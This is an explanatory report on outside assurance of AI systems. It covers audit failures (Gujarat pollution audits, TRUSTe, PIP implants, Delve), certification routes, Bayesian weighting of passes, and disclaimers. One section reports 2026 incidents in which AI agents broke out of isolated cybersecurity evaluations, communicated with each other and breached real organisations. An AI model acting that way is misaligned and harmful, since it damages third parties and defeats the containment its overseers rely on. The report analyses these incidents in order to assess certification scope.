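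Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked under both sets of terms at once reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the result can't be due to the experiment attracting more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new terms. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, whose operators had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

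The false reports had left two signs. First, 73% of the ordinary auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Honest readings can also bunch just below a limit, since a plant may run its filters just hard enough to comply, but the back-checks ruled that out. Second, plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping the measurements.

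Because the researchers made all the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. They also argue that a central pool would achieve little if plants could still seek out a lenient auditor. This supports the earlier doubt about paying AI evaluators from a pool while developers still choose them.

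### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that used robots to test sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A later version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that the difference remained among complex commercial sites alone.

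Certified sites can be less trustworthy than average even if the certifier never takes a bribe, because untrustworthy sites have more to gain from a seal. Suppose 250 of 10,000 sites are untrustworthy. If a tenth of the good sites and about a quarter of the bad ones apply, the certifier gets 975 good applicants and 60 bad ones. If it accepts them all, 5.8% of certified sites will be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all sites. It would have to reject 35 of the 60 bad applicants to make its certified sites as trustworthy as the others. Edelman (2006) points out that a certifier has little reason to try that hard if it gets a fee for every seal it issues and nothing for a refusal.

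TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study. It said its process was rigorous, an average of 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and every successful applicant had to make changes first. In the example, a 12% refusal rate would mean about 124 refusals, twice the number of bad applicants, so it could be high enough to exclude them all. But if TRUSTe refused good and bad applicants at the same rate, 5.8% of the certified sites would still be untrustworthy.

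TRUSTe could have argued more convincingly that its seal and SiteAdvisor's ratings measured different things. The seal was about privacy and informed choice, so a site could qualify by disclosing that it would share visitors' addresses, and still send them a lot of spam. Edelman also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Even so, a visitor who took the seal as a sign that a site was generally safe would have been wrong more often than one who assumed the same of a site without the seal. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better in Edelman's data.

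In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual recertifications it had promised. It also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. According to the FTC (2015), the final order prohibits the company from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes.

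TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10% of its scheduled reviews, according to a press report reproduced in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). The missed reviews all involved clients on multi-year contracts, 90% of whom had two-year contracts and so were reviewed every other year. Although the overall share was small, a visitor to a site with a two-year contract was relying on a seal backed by only half the promised reviews. The visitor could have discovered this by asking for the date of the site's last review, which a seal doesn't normally show.

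### Breast implants with a certified quality system

The French manufacturer PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for the purpose. An estimated 300,000 or more women received the company's implants. Surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures, and in March 2010 French inspectors visited the factory and uncovered the fraud. Until then the implants had carried the CE marking, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system.

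Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical-device law of the time. According to the court's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the firm visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, and in that period never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

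The court held that a notified body had no general duty to do any of those things. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim compensation from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In a case brought by other patients, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it.

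The purchasing records would probably have exposed the fraud. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of approved gel, so if its invoices show only 10 tonnes, two-thirds of the gel must be something else. An auditor could do this calculation in an afternoon. Under the court's reading, though, the auditor had to check the records only if it already had reason for suspicion, and a well-hidden fraud may give no such reason until patients are hurt.

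EU medical-device law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't require the notified body's audits to be unannounced. For software, the equivalent of the gel invoices is a record of which version customers are running. If a provider's technical file describes tests on version 4 of a screening tool and its customers are using version 6, even a perfect file provides little evidence about the version rejecting applicants.

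### Hundreds of reports with the same sentences

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain security reports and certificates, chiefly SOC 2 reports. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Accountants' professional rules require the auditor to be independent and reach its own conclusions from the evidence.

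In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking this process. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) analysed documents from a leaked spreadsheet, including 494 SOC 2 reports, some of them drafts or apparent test files. The same sentence describing a company's security software appeared in 493 of them. The writer alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance, that audit firms signed them without real checks, and that the software offered clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The writer also alleged that clients could complete their risk assessment by accepting ten default risks.

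Shared wording is weak evidence by itself, since many companies use a template to describe their security. The auditors' findings are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 tested whether controls worked over a period of time. According to deepdelver, the auditors wrote in all 259 that the same four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened that would test them. For example, no client had made a significant change to its staff or their roles. If each company had a 99% chance of getting through the period without such a change, the chance that all 259 did so is about 7%. At 90%, it is about one in 700 billion. The finding on security incidents was also missing the same word in every report.

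Delve replied that it does not issue the reports and that its materials are standard templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). But deepdelver had already compared some drafts with the final versions that clients published and found no difference except the auditor's signature. In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, as The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported.

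Much of what is alleged about Delve has not been established. Y Combinator, which had backed the company, cut ties with it, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Villpress reported that Y Combinator's chief executive stressed trust in an internal message but did not confirm any particular allegation, and that no independent public investigation had fully verified the claims. The anonymous writer who made the allegations was plainly hostile. The word counts are more reliable than the writer's account of what Delve's managers knew, because anyone who has the leaked files can check the counts.

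A buyer who suspected a problem could have compared two reports from the same auditor. The price was another possible sign, as it was in Gujarat. According to deepdelver, Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then came down to $6,000 and added an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the report and certificate had cost nothing to produce, $6,000 would have left $30 an hour for the specialists.

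IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may end up liable themselves. The allegations concern security, but ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a risk assessment, and software could fill that in just as easily. A list of ten default risks would be the same for a screening tool and a medical chatbot, and would probably miss the most serious dangers of either.

### AI agents that got out of their tests

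In the cases so far, an assessor examined the wrong thing or, allegedly, nothing. A certificate can also be sound but not cover the activity that later causes harm. Accidents at two leading developers in 2026 might be examples of this.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

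Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate 18 months before its first disclosure. Whether the certificate is relevant to the breaches depends on its scope, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether that includes the environments where Anthropic tests unreleased models or only the products it sells. An OpenAI customer would first have to find out whether the company held such a certificate in July, and then read its scope.

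If the scope left out the test environments, the auditors had no reason to examine them, and the breaches are not evidence that the certification failed. A customer who took the certificate as reassurance about Anthropic's testing would have read too much into it.

Even if the certificate's scope included the test environments, the breaches would not show that the auditors made a mistake. Auditors examine a sample, and a misconfiguration in April could easily fall between two annual visits. The certification would have failed if, for example, the auditors had passed the company despite seeing records showing that nobody checked whether the test environments were properly isolated. To find out whether it failed, a customer would need the certificate, the statement of applicability and probably the audit report.

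A scope statement that doesn't mention internal testing is the warning sign to look for beforehand. Customers should also ask about tests run by outside firms, since Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations in response to the incidents, and a company's own management system may not cover a contractor's computers.

### Warning signs

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests several questions for anyone who receives a SOC 2 report, such as what has changed since the testing and whether the findings make sense. The following list draws on those questions and the cases above.

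- **The fee is lower than the cost of the work.** Ask how many people worked on the assessment, for how many days, and what they tested.
- **Results bunch just inside the limit.** Ask for the underlying data and have someone else repeat a few of the tests.
- **Nobody fails.** Ask the certifier how many applicants it refused last year, how many certificates it withdrew, and for what reasons.
- **The report would fit another company equally well.** Compare it with another report from the same assessor, and look for facts that could only be true of this system.
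- **The conclusions are older than the evidence.** Check that the auditor's draft findings came after the tests and after the company had described its system.
- **The assessor has only read documents, or has announced every visit.** Ask when it last tested the product itself, and which version.
- **The last review is overdue.** Ask for its date, since a current seal or certificate does not prove that the promised checks took place.
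- **The scope doesn't mention the activity that worries you.** Ask for written confirmation of whether it is covered.

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A new audit firm may charge little to win its first clients, and a certifier may reject few applicants because it discourages weak candidates from applying. Two or three signs together are a good reason to ask for the full report before relying on the certificate.

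### Better assurance or none

These cases were included because something went wrong or allegedly did, so they cannot show how often outside assurance fails or whether it is a waste of money. Only the Gujarat study gives a rate, because the researchers started with every eligible plant in two regions.

The Gujarat study is also the strongest argument against abandoning outside audits. Better terms removed most of the false reports, even though the auditors were firms from the same market, doing the same job with the same equipment. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, from 3ie, which funds evaluations of this kind, credits the study with clear recommendations for improving audits. Without the audits, the regulator would have had only its own inspections, and Gujarat's High Court had introduced the audits because those inspections seemed to be failing. A company that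 dispenses with outside auditors likewise has to rely on its own staff, whose conflict of interest is usually greater.

Scepticism about outside assurance is justified for some schemes. If a seal attracts weak applicants and the certifier turns few of them away, buyers would do better to ignore it. Good assurance also costs more. In Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, before the cost of the back-checks.

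AI developers and regulators could copy part of the Gujarat design fairly directly. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on a screening tool, or plant fresh sabotage attempts to see whether a monitor catches them, and the auditor's pay could depend on how well the results agree. Nobody can back-check a forecast of a catastrophe this way. The closest substitute is to give a second auditor the same evidence without the first one's conclusion, and publish both conclusions.

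## Choosing a route and weighing the result

Before ordering outside checks, it is safer for a company to identify the decision that someone else has to make and then work out which checks that decision requires. Without such a plan, the company can pay for a certificate that nobody needed.

1. Name the person you have to convince. "Stakeholders" is too vague, because a purchasing manager, a judge and an underwriter want different evidence.
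2. Write down the decision this person faces, and what would make them decide against you.
3. Write the claim they need confirmed as a sentence that could be false. "We take bias seriously" doesn't qualify. "Version 6 advances qualified applicants over forty at 90% or more of the rate for younger ones" does.
4. Find out whether a law already dictates who must check the claim. If not, choose the route whose assessor examines it.
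5. Before paying, ask the person whether a good result would change their decision, and what scope and date they need.

An employer's lawyer who is worried about an age-discrimination suit, for example, needs a screening tool's selection rates, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't contain. The vendor may still need the certificate if the employer's purchasing department rejects every vendor without one, but it should treat the certificate as an entry requirement and send the lawyer the selection rates as well. When none of the routes covers the claim, handing over the test data and the method is more useful than buying a certificate for something similar.

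### The routes side by side

| | Regulator's decision | Insurance | Organisational certificate | Product certificate | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a product, for a stated use | Specified losses | The management system, within the certificate's scope | One system as configured, such as an AI agent | Whatever the contract lists, which can include a risk argument |
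| Criterion | The requirements of a named law | Whether the premium justifies the risk | A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A standard such as AIUC-1 | Criteria in the contract, a law or a standard |
| Access | The technical file and test results, sometimes the model | The application and performance data, sometimes tests | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | Evidence of controls, and tests of the system | As negotiated |
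| Payer | Usually the maker, through fees | The client, through the premium | The certified organisation | The product's maker | Usually the developer |
| Duration | Up to four or five years for an EU certificate | Usually one year | Three years, with yearly visits | Yearly audit and quarterly tests for AIUC-1 | Until the system or its use changes materially |
| Who bears the cost of error | The maker and anyone harmed | The insurer up to the limit, then the client | Anyone who relied on it or was harmed | Anyone who relied on it or was harmed | The same, and the auditor as far as its contract and the law provide |

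Under all three routes, the company being assessed usually pays for the review, but only the insurer agrees in advance to bear some of the cost if its judgment is wrong.

A buyer may need to combine routes. AIUC recommends, for example, that banks use their suppliers' certificates as background and then assess their own configuration.

### A screening tool sold in the EU and the US

Consider a vendor with one office that sells a screening tool to employers in Germany and several American states, and is making its plans in December 2026. In the EU it must complete its own conformity assessment by 2 December 2027, and no outsider has to take part. No American authority has to approve the tool before sale, but state and city laws put duties on the employers who use it:

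- **New York City** forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.
- **Illinois** has since January 2026 treated it as a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. Employers must also give notice, but the state has postponed its detailed rules, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).
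- **Colorado** will require notice before use, an explanation and human review after an adverse decision, and three years of records from 1 January 2027.
- **California** will require employers above a certain size to offer an opt-out or a human appeal from the same date, if the tool in effect replaces human decisions. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, this doesn't apply to a tool that solely assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination.
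- **Connecticut** will require notice from 1 October 2027, and courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

Of these laws, only New York City's requires an outside assessor. The employer is responsible for the audit, but the vendor can commission it, according to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer using the tool for the first time can rely on an audit based on other employers' data. After that, it can rely on a shared audit only if it gave the auditor data from its own use. The vendor's contracts should therefore require customers to supply this data, or their second-year audits may not count.

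The city's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but does not have to cover age, so it need not address a complaint like Derek Mobley's. The city also doesn't approve auditors, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), one group of practitioners dealt with this by turning the law into explicit audit criteria. Before hiring an auditor, the vendor should ask for such criteria in writing and have age added to them.

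An employer can also comply with the law and publish a poor result. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits and found that 53% included at least one group whose rate was less than 80% of the comparison group's. The law sets no minimum, and the city doesn't require employers to take any specific action in response to the result, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

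Missing data can hide a worse result. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 45% of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 50% of the most successful group, a ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants who did not state their group all belonged to this one and were not advanced, its rate would fall to 30% (45 ÷ 150) and the ratio to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.80 under this extreme assumption, and 28% if the missing applicants were distributed across groups as the known ones were. The vendor can make its audits more informative by helping employers collect data on sex and race.

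Customers will probably want more than the law requires. Washington Legal Foundation's article advises employers to negotiate for transparency, notice of changes and help with audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns employers not to assume that a vendor's audit complies with the law, since New York City can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day.

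Colorado law gives employers another reason to ask for evidence. It voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or an employer for its own discrimination, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Liability depends on fault, as Mondaq's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations On Employers* explains. An employer therefore can't rely on a vendor's promise to pay for the employer's own discrimination, and needs to know how the tool behaves. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until the end of 2030 must generally give a business 60 days to fix a violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

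### What to do first, and what it costs

The vendor should start by testing its tool by age, sex, race and ethnicity, because almost every later step uses the results. In the same month it needs to give its Colorado and California customers the information for their notices. The New York audit comes next if any customer there lacks a current one.

Once the vendor has test results, it can apply for insurance. An academic quoted in ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* says underwriters increasingly look for a list of the company's models, human checks on important decisions, monitoring for bias after release and a plan for AI failures. The vendor will need similar records for the EU, so it can prepare them once.

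ISO/IEC 42001 certification should wait until a customer confirms that it matters. Elevate's *ISO 42001 Certification* estimates that most organisations take four to nine months, so a vendor that starts in January 2027 could expect a certificate between May and October. Published prices come mostly from companies that sell related services, and they vary:

- Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* estimates $7,000 to $20,000 for the initial certification.
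- Elevate reports that Schellman quotes $20,000 to $40,000 for the two-stage audit.
- ISMS.online puts the yearly surveillance audits at £1,500 to £5,000 each, and outside consultants, if the company uses them, at £4,000 to £22,500.

Elevate also notes that a company can do the same work without certification. The audit fee pays only for outside confirmation, so a vendor can compare the fee directly with the contracts it would lose without a certificate.

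The EU assessment may cost more than the certificate, even though the vendor does it alone. Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, a draft of internal guidance, estimates 268 to 536 hours of work, or €32,000 to €64,000, and then €12,000 to €25,000 a year. This is one company's planning figure and may be too low for a vendor that has no quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the analyst Ben Mueller defended a much higher estimate, which included hundreds of thousands of euros for setting up such a system. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one. CEPS (2021), whose researchers had studied the costs for the Commission, called the figures in Mueller's study grossly exaggerated. The argument was about the cost to the whole European economy, but a vendor can settle the main point for itself by checking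 which of the required procedures it already has. It should begin early in 2027, because the EU deadline applies whether or not a customer asks for the assessment.

A biometric product would cost more because it would currently need a notified body. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists an application fee of €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites, €2,390 a day to assess the quality management system and €4,356 a day to assess the technical file. With four days for the quality management system and six for the technical file, the total would be about €42,000, plus an annual fee of at least €2,720. BSI was still seeking designation when it published these prices. Bauer Group's draft excludes selling any product in the EU that needs third-party assessment, so the vendor should work out these costs before it adds a biometric feature.

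### A frontier developer's report on catastrophic risk

Suppose a developer reports that its new model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. Its board has to decide whether to release the model, and needs to know whether the evidence supports that figure.

None of the standard routes addresses this claim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, AIUC-1 has only light requirements on catastrophic misuse, ordinary insurance pays only up to the policy limit, and the EU's AI Office doesn't have to approve the report. The board therefore needs an independent audit of the argument itself, with access to the logs, tests and staff behind it.

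The auditors can't measure a probability of 1 in 100,000 either. But if they find that a supporting claim fails, for example because skilled attackers can defeat the safeguards, the board can delay the release or limit who gets access to the model.

Other readers of the report need different claims confirmed. A state official may want to know whether the developer followed its published framework, which an auditor can check against records. A bank that plans to use the model for customer service is mostly deciding about its own system. It needs a test of that system with its own data and permissions, because a favourable audit of the catastrophe report would hardly help it decide. The board would learn little from the bank's test.

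### How much a pass should change an estimate

Once a result arrives, the reader has to decide how much it should change their mind. Call an assessment sound if its evidence supports its conclusion. The weight of a pass depends on how often the assessor passes sound assessments compared with unsound ones:

posterior odds = prior odds × (pass rate of sound assessments ÷ pass rate of unsound assessments)

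Suppose a reader thinks an assessment has a 70% chance of being sound before seeing any outside result. The prior odds are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. The pass rates below are illustrative assumptions.

A lenient assessor passes 95% of sound assessments and 60% of unsound ones. The ratio of these rates is about 1.58, so a pass raises the odds that an assessment is sound to about 3.69, a probability of about 79%. A strict assessor passes 90% of sound assessments and 10% of unsound ones. The ratio is 9, so a pass raises the odds to 21, a probability of about 95%.

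The same result is easier to see with 1,000 assessments, of which 700 are sound. The lenient assessor passes 665 sound and 180 unsound assessments, so about one pass in five is a mistake. The strict assessor passes 630 sound and 30 unsound ones, so about one pass in 22 is a mistake. The strict assessor also wrongly fails 70 sound assessments, twice as many as the lenient one.

A reader's initial confidence in the assessment matters as much as the assessor's strictness. A reader who gave the assessment a 30% chance of being sound would raise that to 79% after a pass from the strict assessor. A reader who started at 70% would reach about the same figure after a pass from the lenient one.

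These figures assume that the company went to one assessor and would have disclosed a failure. If it can try three strict assessors and show only a pass, an unsound assessment has a 27% chance of getting at least one pass, provided the three judge independently. A reader who started out 70% confident that the assessment was sound should then end at about 90% rather than 95%. Readers therefore have a reason to ask a company how many assessors it approached.

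For the catastrophe report, even 95% confidence in the argument may not be enough. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is sound, but 1 in 100 if it isn't. A reader who gives the argument a 70% chance of being sound should put the overall risk at about 1 in 330. A pass from the strict assessor lowers this to about 1 in 2,200, which is much better but still far above 1 in 100,000. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is unsound. A board that wants to rely on the developer's figure has to reduce that 5% further, or add safeguards that would work even if the argument failed.

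### Why nobody publishes the pass rates

To calculate real pass rates, someone has to know which assessments were sound. The assessor doesn't know this for certain, which is why it sometimes passes unsound ones. Certifiers also rarely publish how many applicants they refuse, and even a refusal rate would not show how many refusals were correct.

Two reviews of bias audits in New York City allow a rough estimate of this ratio for one kind of check. City officials reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, DLA Piper reports. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Suppose there were 17 real violations, each in a different audit, and the city's finding was one of them. The officials then passed all 15 compliant audits and 16 of the 17 others. A compliant audit was therefore only about 1.06 times as likely to pass as a non-compliant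 one, so a pass should raise a reader's confidence that an audit complied from 70% to only about 71%. The true figure could differ, because the Comptroller called the problems potential and several may come from the same audit. The check also covered compliance with the law, not whether the tools were fair.

Some tests provide no information. Gerchick and colleagues found bias audits that used made-up applicants with randomly generated scores. A fair tool and an unfair one would pass such a test equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should not change. They also found an auditor that awarded passes based on its own standards but had apparently never published a fail. Readers have no reason to assume a high ratio for that auditor's passes, though it isn't necessarily lenient, since companies might keep their failures private.

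Better data would come from repeating a random sample of an assessor's work, as researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. An accreditation body could also plant errors in sound files and count how many the assessor misses, but it would need many files for a precise estimate. If an assessor passed 12 of 20 flawed files, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate on unsound assessments would run from about 36% to 81%. If it also passed 95% of sound assessments, a pass would raise a reader's confidence that an assessment was sound from 70% to somewhere between 73% and 86%. For products with frequent, measurable errors, a certifier could also compare later complaints about products it passed with complaints about those it refused.

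Until assessors publish figures like these, a reader can check whether the decision changes across a few plausible pass rates. If it is the same at 10% and 60%, the reader doesn't need the exact figure.

### When several passes count as one

A company may present several confirmations together, such as a certificate, an insurance policy and a favourable customer review. If each came from a lenient but independent assessor, three passes would raise a reader's confidence from 70% to about 90%. But the confirmations may all depend on the same evidence, in which case the increase should be smaller.

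Suppose the screening-tool vendor tests its own tool on data with hardly any applicants over sixty. A certifier confirms that the vendor did the test and kept the records. An insurer sees the certificate and offers cover, and a customer buys the tool because the vendor is certified and insured. If the test missed a serious bias against older applicants, the certifier, insurer and customer would miss it too.

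For each further check, the formula must use the pass rates among assessments that have already passed the earlier checks. If the insurer accepts every certified vendor, sound or unsound, the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 79%. If the insurer also asks a few questions of its own, and accepts 98% of the sound certified vendors and 90% of the unsound ones, the estimate rises to only about 80%.

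Gerchick and colleagues found something similar in New York. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted bias audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the audits probably included results from the same analyses. The city allows employers to share an audit, so this may be legal. But someone who found the same figures on four companies' websites could easily think that four separate tests had agreed. The researchers could not always tell why results matched, because the audits did not explain where they overlapped.

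A buyer can uncover this dependence by asking each assessor which evidence it collected itself. If the insurer only read the certificate and the certifier only read the vendor's test report, the buyer has one test and should judge the tool on the quality of that test. Two assessors can also make the same mistake without sharing data, for example if both use a method that ignores applicants who gave up halfway through the form.

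Independent evidence would add much more. An outside statistician could take actual selection rates from several employers, including rates for applicants over sixty, and compare groups with similar qualifications. If that check had the strict assessor's pass rates, even for the flaws the certifier missed, a pass would raise the reader's confidence from 79% to about 97%. A fail would lower it to about 29%, which no number of further passes based on the vendor's own test could have done. A vendor with money for one more check should therefore pay for the statistician rather than another certificate, and should let the statistician publish the result either way.

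## Why developers disclaim approval, acceptance and certification

A developer with no outside confirmation can say so in a disclaimer, a statement by which an author limits what readers may infer from a document or rely on in it. The developer might write, "No regulator has approved this framework, no insurer has accepted it and no third party has certified it." Published disclaimers are seldom this complete, and many deny something other than approval, acceptance or certification.

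### What published disclaimers deny

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes the agency's usual notice that naming a product is not an endorsement. The notice does not cover companies that later adopt the framework. A vendor would still be wrong to cite its use of the framework as NIST's endorsement, but for reasons other than this notice.

Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies run on their own AI. The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), warns that the tests do not guarantee that a system is completely safe or free from risks or biases. IMDA, one of the agencies behind the project, gives a similar warning on its web page *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. The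 framework also has "no pass or fail", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). That comes close to denying certification, since a certificate confirms that something met a requirement.

The ABI, the trade body for British insurers, published its *AI Guide* (2024) to help members use AI responsibly. The guide warns them not to rely on it as professional advice. The disclaimer doesn't address whether insurers accept the guide's approach to risk, though a reader could easily assume they do because their trade body published it.

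The software company FlowForma sells FlowAssure, an AI tool that assesses the risks of a customer's suppliers. FlowForma forbids customers to use the results for "legal or regulatory compliance certification" or as a replacement for an audit. The *Insurance AI Governance Framework*, an unsigned online tool, sorts proposed uses of AI in insurance into tiers by fixed rules and refers questions about cover to brokers, insurers and lawyers.

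| Disclaimer | Regulatory approval | Insurer acceptance | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AI Verify | Not addressed | Not addressed | Denied in effect |
| ABI guide | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| FlowAssure | Not addressed | Not addressed | Denied for legal compliance |
| *Insurance AI Governance Framework* | Left to others | Left to others | Not addressed |

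None of these statements rules out insurer acceptance of the method, so none covers all three kinds of validation. Readers who want to know about approval, insurer acceptance or certification will usually have to ask.

Singapore's AI Verify has no pass mark, so a company can complete its tests even if its model performs badly. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) covers an invented company's credit-risk model. All three technical tests ran "successfully", but the model was right only 50% of the time, and only 26% of the time on data that the software had altered to cause errors. Of the 85 process checks, the company reported documentary evidence for 32, had not implemented 29, and marked 24 as not applicable. A real vendor with these results could truthfully advertise that it had completed every AI Verify test. It could not delete the 29 missing checks and still call the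 document an AI Verify Report, because the Foundation allows that name only for unmodified reports.

### When there is nobody to ask

The simplest reason for a disclaimer is that it is true. None of the three routes normally ends in a decision on whether a company's AI risk method works. The three-part statement above would therefore be accurate for almost every framework, good or bad. Its ratio, in the previous section's terms, is close to 1, so it should hardly change a reader's estimate of the framework's quality. It mainly helps readers who wrongly assumed that someone had approved the framework.

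Research also points to a lack of suitable schemes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which draws on pilot projects and expert interviews, concludes that current AI assurance standards are largely private and inconsistent across organisations. Its researchers had an incentive to find this gap because they propose a framework to fill it.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major framework for regulating AI quantifies acceptable risk or provides a technical way to verify that a system stays within it. It proposes that an authority set a maximum probability of failure and a range of input changes that the system must tolerate. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system stays within the limit. The paper tries this on an automatic emergency brake and produces a certificate with a defined scope and a trigger for re-certification.

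If the authority set the limit at one failure in 100,000, a developer that simply counted failures would need about 300,000 representative test cases without any failures to be 95% confident of meeting it. That might be feasible for a brake tested in a simulator. But the certificate would cover the brake, not its maker's general method for judging risks, and the paper leaves bias and general-purpose models as open problems.

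The lack of a certification scheme does not excuse a company from having its method reviewed, because it can still pay an independent auditor to examine the method and publish the result.

### Claiming an endorsement that nobody gave

A developer may also worry that readers will infer an endorsement that doesn't exist, because a false claim of endorsement can be unlawful. In the United States, section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices and was the basis of the TRUSTe case. Under 21 CFR 807.97, makers of medical devices may not present FDA clearance as official approval.

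EU consumer law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including displaying a quality mark without authorisation, falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product, and falsely claiming that a code of conduct has an official endorsement. These rules protect consumers, so a vendor selling a screening tool to employers would instead have to comply with the rules on misleading advertising to businesses.

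Under Regulation 765/2008, a manufacturer may put the CE marking only on products for which a specific EU law provides for it. No such law covers written risk frameworks, so a framework cannot carry the marking, even if the AI system the framework describes does.

ISO controls its name and logo partly through trademark law. It asks certified companies to name the standard in full, as in "ISO 9001:2015 certified", rather than write "ISO certified", and it doesn't let them use its logo without permission.

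None of these rules requires a disclaimer from a developer that claims no endorsement. A disclaimer is more useful when something else in the document suggests an endorsement. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* matches its checks to ISO/IEC 42001 and includes praise for this from the chair of the ISO/IEC committee on AI. A company that completes the checks could easily believe that it has some form of ISO approval. A sentence beside the praise, stating that completing the checks does not lead to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would prevent that mistake.

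### Readers who rely on a document

An author may also want protection from claims by readers who lose money by following the framework. In English law, such a claim is for negligent misstatement, and in the case that established it, the defendant avoided liability because of a disclaimer.

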